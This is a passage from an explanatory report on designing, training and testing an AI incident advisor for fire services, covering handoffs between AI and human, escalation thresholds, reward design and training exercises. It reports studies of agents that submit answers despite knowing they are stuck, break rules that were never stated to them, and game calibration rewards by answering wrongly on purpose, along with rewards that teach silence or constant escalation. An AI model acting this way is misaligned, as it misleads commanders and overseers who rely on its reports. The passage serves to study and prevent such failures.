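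All the results about switching come from a simulation built on the assumption that checking works. In that simulation, the program that learned when to switch scored higher than leaving either the AI or the human in charge throughout. The best amount of human control depended heavily on the settings. When the AI started in charge, the human had control 46.4% of the time in the standard case, 0.9% when each incident raised later risk by half the standard amount, and 73.6% when it raised later risk by 1.5 times the standard amount. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut the human's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. A fire service would need to measure its own costs and error rates before taking a switching rule from these figures.

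The model also assumes that the supervisor sees every incident immediately, whereas a clogging pump may go unnoticed for an hour. It includes a penalty for each handoff but treats the human as equally capable in the first minute and the tenth. This leaves out the problem Bainbridge described, that an operator who takes over needs time to learn the situation. Allowing for it would favour taking over earlier, while there is still time to learn, and changing hands less often.

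The model does support caution about returning control to the machine too soon. After a cluster of errors, the risk may stay high even when the basin looks normal again, so a steady gauge alone is a poor reason to hand back the pumps. Regulation 157 sets stricter conditions for switching a system on than for switching it off. The driver must activate it deliberately, and its self-check must find no fault. After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the system stays off until the next engine start.

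At the warehouse, technicians replace the cable at 16:05. For ten minutes, the operator keeps running the pumps while the advisor displays the speeds it would choose, and the operator checks for any that seem wrong. The operations chief then renews the delegation, and the advisor repeats its limits back. The operator hands over one pump, waits to see the basin respond, hands over the other and stays at the panel. If the advisor loses its connection again, the operator will keep the pumps until the fire is out, because each further transfer would use another six minutes of the basin's spare capacity.

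## Training and testing the advisor

In the warehouse example, the advisor escalates when it should. A real model has to be trained to do this, and a fire service has to test it before a crew depends on it. An escalation leaves a record that people can mark as right or wrong, but a failure to escalate may leave no record, so it is hard to train against and test for.

### Passing on the hard cases

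In 1970, long before language models, C. K. Chow analysed when a pattern-recognition machine, such as one that reads printed characters, should reject a case and leave it to a person. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and t for a rejection, the machine should reject whenever its best guess has less than a 1 − t chance of being right. This is another form of the cost rule for interruptions. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same threshold for language-model agents. If the penalty is 1 for an escalation and 10 for a wrong action, the agent should act by itself only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

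Chow's rule ignores the chance that the person is wrong too. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel addressed this in 2018 with "learning to defer", in which a model trains on people's past decisions as well as the right answers and learns to hand over the cases that people judge better. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag supplied a training objective that, with enough data, leads to the most accurate rule, which is to defer when the person is more likely than the model to be right. Suppose the advisor is 80% sure that a camera shows smoke rather than steam, and a commander looking at the same picture would be right 70% of the time. If an error is ten times as bad as an escalation, Chow's rule would escalate, but learning to defer would not.

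A fire service would need many recorded decisions to learn where its commanders do better than the advisor. Records from quiet drills would also overstate how well a commander judges a picture while listening to two radios. Accuracy is only one reason to defer, since the outfall decision belongs to the commander even if the advisor would judge it better.

### How well agents ask for help

Language-model agents are still bad at asking for help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled three to five necessary facts in each of 300 database and programming tasks. An agent could recover a fact by asking a simulated colleague the right question. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

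| | Database, all facts given | Database, must ask | Programming, all facts given | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions. The test is also strict, because a model fails a task if even one fact is still missing, and the simulated colleague dismisses any question that doesn't target a missing fact. Still, the models could do most of the work once they had the facts.

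The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing a problem, but Claude Opus 4.6 often did notice. In 45% of the cases the researchers classed as its alignment failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. A test of an incident advisor should therefore check separately whether the advisor detects a problem and whether it tells anyone.

Agents also found most of the gaps only by working on the task. On the database tasks, Claude identified 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written instructions. A one-page scenario would not show whether an advisor can find gaps as it works, so a fire service needs tests that unfold over time.

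Asking about everything does not solve the problem. Trinh and colleagues score agents on the harmonic mean of the share of questions that are relevant and the share of missing facts that the agent asks about. An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and recovers four of five missing facts has rates of 8% and 80%. Its score is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80), or 14.5%.

The timing of an agent's questions also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of supplying missing facts at set points during tasks. On one set of short tasks, agents succeeded in 78% of cases if they were told the goal a tenth of the way through, and in 40% if they were never told it. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal no longer helped. Missing inputs, such as which file to use, were worth supplying until about halfway. Some of these comparisons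 rest on few tasks. When three models could ask freely, one asked in 52% of sessions, another in 23% and the third never. The first two asked, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through, which was too late for a question about the goal.

Missing rules may be the most dangerous gap in an advisor's instructions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. When the instructions left out a rule about what the agent must not do, agents finished 77.5% of tasks, about the same as with full instructions, and broke the rule every time they finished. An agent can't be expected to guess an unstated rule, but these agents seldom asked what they were allowed to do. If the warehouse delegation didn't mention the outfall, an advisor like this might complete its task by draining the basin into the river.

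The harness, the software surrounding the model, affected how often agents asked questions at least as much as the model did. When instructions were incomplete, agents in one harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. A fire service should therefore test the complete system it will use, and test it again after changing the harness.

Planners also cannot assume that a model weighs errors against escalations as they do. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then let them act or escalate. One model escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was 53%. A smaller model from the same company did so at 91%, and two others would have escalated more than half the time even at 100%. Telling a model that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, and letting it reason at length, raised the share of correct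 decisions from 62.0% to 78.8% for one model and from 64.7% to 87.1% for another.

Training on worked examples did better still. A small model that learned to read the stated accuracy and calculate the expected loss made almost perfect decisions, including on a subject it had not trained on. Without the stated accuracy, only about 84% of its decisions were correct, because it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and applied the correct arithmetic to it. The model had learned the decision rule but not its own error rate, so an incident advisor should get its accuracy figure from its measured record.

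### Rewards that teach silence

Developers can also train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model learns whatever behaviour scores well, even if the designers wanted something else. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know".

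One remedy, proposed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), is to penalize wrong answers and tell the model the penalty. A right answer could earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer −9. If the model is 90% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as for "I don't know", so it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. These scores are equivalent to penalties of 0 for a right answer, 1 for escalating, and 10 for a mistake.

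The scores train the advisor correctly only if graders catch its misses. Suppose an escalation carries a penalty of 1 and a miss carries a penalty of 10, so the advisor should escalate whenever the chance of harm is above 10%. If graders catch only half the misses, the average penalty for staying silent before a harmful event falls to 5, and the advisor learns to escalate only above 20%. At a 15% chance of harm, the expected penalty for silence should be 1.5, which is more than the penalty for escalating. With half the misses uncaught, it is only 0.75, so the advisor learns to stay silent.

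| Share of misses that graders catch | Threshold the model learns |
|---|---|
| All | 10% |
| Half | 20% |
| A quarter | 40% |
| A tenth | 100%, so it never escalates |

Graders are likely to overlook misses because they have nothing to read when the advisor stays silent. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) describes the same problem in hospitals. If an AI fails to flag a disease and the doctor misses it too, the incident report records the doctor's oversight but doesn't mention the AI. A developer who collected training cases from such reports would find few of the AI's misses.

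Planners can measure the problem by hiding known misses among the records and counting how many the graders find. If they find half, doubling the penalty to 20 brings the average threshold back to 10%. But some misses are easier to spot than others. Suppose graders catch 90% of the misses that injure someone at the scene and 10% of those that contaminate a river. With a penalty of 20, the threshold becomes about 6% for injuries and 50% for contamination, so the model would raise too many alarms about injuries and too few about the river. A better fix is to have graders check randomly chosen quiet periods against what later turned out to be true.

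### Rewards that teach escalating everything

If graders penalize misses but not needless alerts, the best policy for the model is to escalate everything. Suppose each miss causes a loss of 10 and each alert a loss of 1. In 100 situations that each have a 2% chance of harm, silence has an expected loss of 100 × 0.02 × 10 = 20, while escalating every time has a loss of 100. The model that always escalates still gets a perfect score for avoiding misses, but the commander may stop listening to it.

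The penalty for asking can also be too small. Trinh and colleagues trained a model to ask better questions by giving it 0.3 points for each relevant question and taking away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The model improved on both programming and database tasks, even when it had trained on only one kind. But counting only the per-question points, asking raises the model's expected score whenever a question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. At that threshold, three in four questions could be useless, which a colleague at a desk might tolerate but an incident commander would not.

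Even well-chosen scores can produce a model that always gives up. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to cross a maze. It earned 1 for reaching the goal, 0.4 for retreating to an easily reached safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. With two standard training methods, it soon retreated every time. In further trials with one of the methods, the program still always retreated when the reward for retreating was 0.3 or more, but almost never did when the reward was 0.1. These methods learn by comparing attempts, so they can learn almost nothing more once nearly every attempt ends on the safe square.

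The researchers changed the quantity that training maximises to

(1 − c) × log S + c × log(1 − E),

where S is the chance of success, E the chance of an error, and c the value of falling back. As S approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, which keeps pushing the model to attempt the task. On hard mathematics problems, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered success by only 3.1 points. But the model must have declined at least 73% of the problems to do this. That is sensible for a small model facing problems beyond its ability, but a commander could not take over three-quarters of an advisor's work.

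Falling back didn't always reduce success. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, a model that earned credit for stopping safely won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model that earned no such credit won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%, with more of its errors late in the game, when the model could win only by gambling. An advisor that earned points only for saving the river might similarly take bigger risks with the pumps as the basin filled.

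The formula can reward a model for sometimes attempting actions that an advisor must never take. If the model can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones, and its attempts succeed with a probability s below c, it maximizes the formula by attempting the action (1 − c) / (1 − s) of the time. Penalties of 1 and 10 correspond to c = 0.9, so a model with a 50% chance of success would still try one time in five. The separate checker that blocks the outfall command is therefore necessary however well the training goes.

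### Rewarding honest confidence

Training a model to decide when to escalate builds in one fixed weighting of missed escalations against unnecessary ones. It is more flexible to train the model to report an honest probability and have ordinary software apply the thresholds, but the most obvious way of scoring probabilities teaches the model to exaggerate them.

Suppose smoke arrives after 30% of forecasts of a certain kind. A grader could record 1 when smoke arrives and 0 when it doesn't, then penalise the model by the gap between its forecast and the recorded number. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, squares the gap.

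| Stated chance | Average penalty, plain gap | Average penalty, squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.57 |

Under the plain gap, the model does best by saying there is no chance of smoke. Under the squared gap, it does best by telling the truth. If the true chance is p and the model says q, the average squared penalty is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on the probability the model reports, and the first is zero only when q = p. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Another proper scoring rule is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome.

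*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a reward based on the Brier score equals the average reward over all possible risk thresholds, if each is equally likely. Training with this reward therefore doesn't encourage the model to shade its estimate towards any one threshold. In the warehouse, the advisor can compare the same estimate with both the 5% threshold for interrupting the commander and the 40% threshold for recommending withdrawal.

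Proper scoring rules can still reward wrong answers if the model can influence what it is predicting. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained models to answer questions and state their confidence. When the only reward was the Brier score or the logarithmic score, a model's accuracy fell almost to zero because it learned to give wrong answers with almost no confidence, which earns a nearly perfect score under either rule.

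*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by adding a point for a right answer. A model that states its true chance p then scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which always rises with p, so the model does best by answering as well as it can. Doubling the Brier penalty removes this incentive, because the average becomes p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below one half. The model then scores higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with no confidence, which scores zero. When Tan and colleagues tried the doubled penalty on one set of questions, accuracy was 53.0% on the easy ones and 9.6% on the hard ones, compared with 62.7% and 21.0% under a reward for correctness alone.

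Developers can safely score the smoke forecast with the Brier score alone, because an advisor can't make smoke arrive. But an advisor that both runs the pumps and predicts whether the basin will overflow could guarantee a correct prediction by forecasting an overflow and then letting it happen. Developers should score pumping and prediction together or give them to separate programs.

With the combined reward, Damani and colleagues reduced average calibration error from 37 percentage points to 3 on questions like those in training, while accuracy stayed near 62%. On unfamiliar subjects, the error was still 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary training. A model that learned calibration on encyclopaedia questions therefore still needs its calibration tested on questions about fires.

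### Exercises with planted errors

Developers can replay thousands of recorded or invented incidents to test the advisor alone. To test the commander and the advisor together, a fire service has to run exercises in which instructors deliberately make some things go wrong. They can alter the advisor's messages so that every team faces the same error, preferably one that the model has made.

| Planted problem | In the warehouse exercise | What the instructors look for |
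|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | The advisor reports the loading dock empty while someone is inside | Does anyone check before the water goes in? |
| Missed danger | The wind turns and the advisor gives no warning | Does the crew or safety officer still notice? |
| Missing data | The upwind station fails at 14:05 | Does the advisor announce that its estimate has expired? |
| Absent commander | The commander's radio dies at 14:20 | Does the deputy get the outfall question in time? |
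| Handoff during the incident | A relief commander arrives at 14:40, and the briefing wrongly says the power is off | Does the error survive the handoff, and does everyone know who is in command? |

The missed danger is the easiest case to leave out of an exercise, since the advisor appears to do nothing. It tests for what Karraz and Shahin call "AI omission trust", the mistake of taking an AI's silence as a sign that all is well. They expect this mistake to grow as people come to trust the AI, and they point out that asking people to make their own judgement first can't help when there is no advice to prompt them. They haven't tested the idea, but instructors can do so by giving some teams the advisor and others no advisor, then comparing how quickly each group notices the wind change that the advisor doesn't flag.

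The exercise also needs quiet stretches, in which nothing deserves an alert. Without them, an advisor that escalates everything would look excellent.

### What to measure

Before each exercise, instructors should list the events that require an escalation and the latest time at which escalating each one would still be useful. They can then calculate the following measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
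|---|---|
| Missed escalations | Share of the listed events that the advisor didn't escalate in time |
| Needless escalations | Alerts per hour that reviewers judge not worth the interruption |
| Minutes left | Latest useful time minus the time the alert reached someone who could decide |
| Time to understand | Time from the start of the alert until the commander's words or orders show a correct grasp of it |
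| Overreliance | Share of wrong recommendations that the commander followed |
| Underreliance | Share of right recommendations that the commander rejected |
| Facts lost in handoff | Share of listed facts that the new commander can't state afterwards |

The 14:08 smoke warning gave the commander two minutes to act. Instructors should report the shortest warning times as well as the average, because someone can still die if an advisor gives ten minutes' warning at most fires but none at a few. After a handoff, they should count the commander's false beliefs separately from the facts the commander is missing, since a commander who wrongly believes the power is off has less reason to ask than one who doesn't know.

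Tests have to measure both overreliance and underreliance. Suppose commanders receive 60 right and 20 wrong recommendations. They reject 9 of the right ones (underreliance) and follow 8 of the wrong ones (overreliance), so they make 63 good decisions out of 80. After a lecture on the dangers of AI, they follow only 4 wrong recommendations, which halves overreliance. But they also reject 24 right ones, so their good decisions fall to 52.

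How often commanders agree with the AI doesn't show whether they followed right advice or wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that distinguished the two. Most asked people for their own answer before showing the advice, which reveals whether the advice changed their minds. Asking for an answer first would alter a fire exercise too much, but instructors can estimate the advice's effect by giving the same decisions to commanders without an advisor. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so published rates of overreliance are a poor substitute for a fire service's own measurements.

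### How many events are enough

Suppose an advisor escalates correctly in 20 must-escalate events out of 20. If its true miss rate were 5%, it would still have a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of a perfect result. To claim at 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, testers need enough events to make that chance less than 5%:

0.95ⁿ < 0.05, so n > log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4.

That takes 59 events without a miss. Twenty perfect events support only a claim that the miss rate is below 14%.

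| Claim at 95% confidence | Misses in the test | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 5% | 0 | 59 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 1 | 93 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 0 | 299 |

Testers must decide beforehand how many events to use and how many misses to allow. If they keep testing until the advisor gets 59 successes in a row, even a poor advisor will eventually pass. The events must also be independent and resemble those the service will face, so 59 versions of the same wind shift count for little more than one event. If developers fix a fault that the test revealed, they need 59 new events, because the old ones are no longer a fair test of the new version.

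At four events per exercise, a team would need 15 exercises to reach 59 events. Replays can supply enough events to test the advisor alone, but they show only whether it sent a warning, not whether the commander would have noticed it.

### Whether the team gets better

An accurate advisor can make its commander's decisions worse. Suppose a commander alone makes 80% of decisions correctly, and the advisor is right 90% of the time. When the advice is right, the commander dismisses it if it conflicts with a first impression, and so still decides correctly only 80% of the time. When the advice is wrong, it usually persuades the commander, who then decides correctly only 30% of the time. Together they make 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 75% of decisions correctly, five percentage points fewer than the commander alone. In the Copenhagen trial, the alerts did not harm the dispatchers' performance, but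 they barely improved it.

A fair test randomly assigns commanders to work with or without the advisor, gives both groups the same incidents, and counts outcomes such as people left in smoke. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 80% to 90%, the test needs about 200 decisions in each group. In practice it needs more, because decisions by the same commander tend to be similar. Few fire services could manage this alone, but several could pool their exercises.

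Testers should also confirm that any improvement came from the feature they are testing. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, added a monitor that hands a failing agent's task to a person. Success rose from 75.8% to 83.6%, which Xu attributes to the monitor. That is about 40 extra successes in 517 runs, but the monitor made only three handoffs, so handoffs can account for at most three of those successes.

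### Practice for commanders

Commanders need to see the advisor fail in an exercise before it fails at a fire. A lecture on its error rate can't replace the experience of discovering, ten minutes into an exercise, that the advisor was wrong to report a loading dock empty. But exercises can make commanders too suspicious. If a quarter of the advice is wrong in exercises and only one recommendation in 50 is wrong in service, commanders who learn from the exercises will reject too much good advice. Instructors should include some exercises with no planted errors and tell commanders afterwards what the advisor's error rate is in service.

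Instructors should check that the practice works, because well-meant measures often don't. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions reportedly improved people's use of AI advice in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

Commanders also have to practise without the advisor, or the skills they need when it fails will fade. Some exercises should start without it. In others, trainers should switch it off halfway through, when the commander depends on its map and the pump operator has not touched the controls for an hour. If a team copes much worse than it did before the service bought the advisor, the team needs more practice without it.

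After each exercise or fire, the commander and a reviewer can go through the log of advice, estimates and reasons. They should judge each decision by what people knew at the time. If the commander withdraws the crew because of a 50% forecast of smoke and none comes, the decision may still have been right. The review should also cover a few randomly chosen periods in which the advisor was silent, so that its developers can find some of the missed escalations that incident reports leave out.

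The way a service reviews decisions also trains its commanders. If it questions them only when they reject advice that turns out to be right, they will learn to accept everything, just as a model learns to escalate everything when training penalizes only missed escalations. Reviewers should give equal time to cases where a commander followed bad advice.
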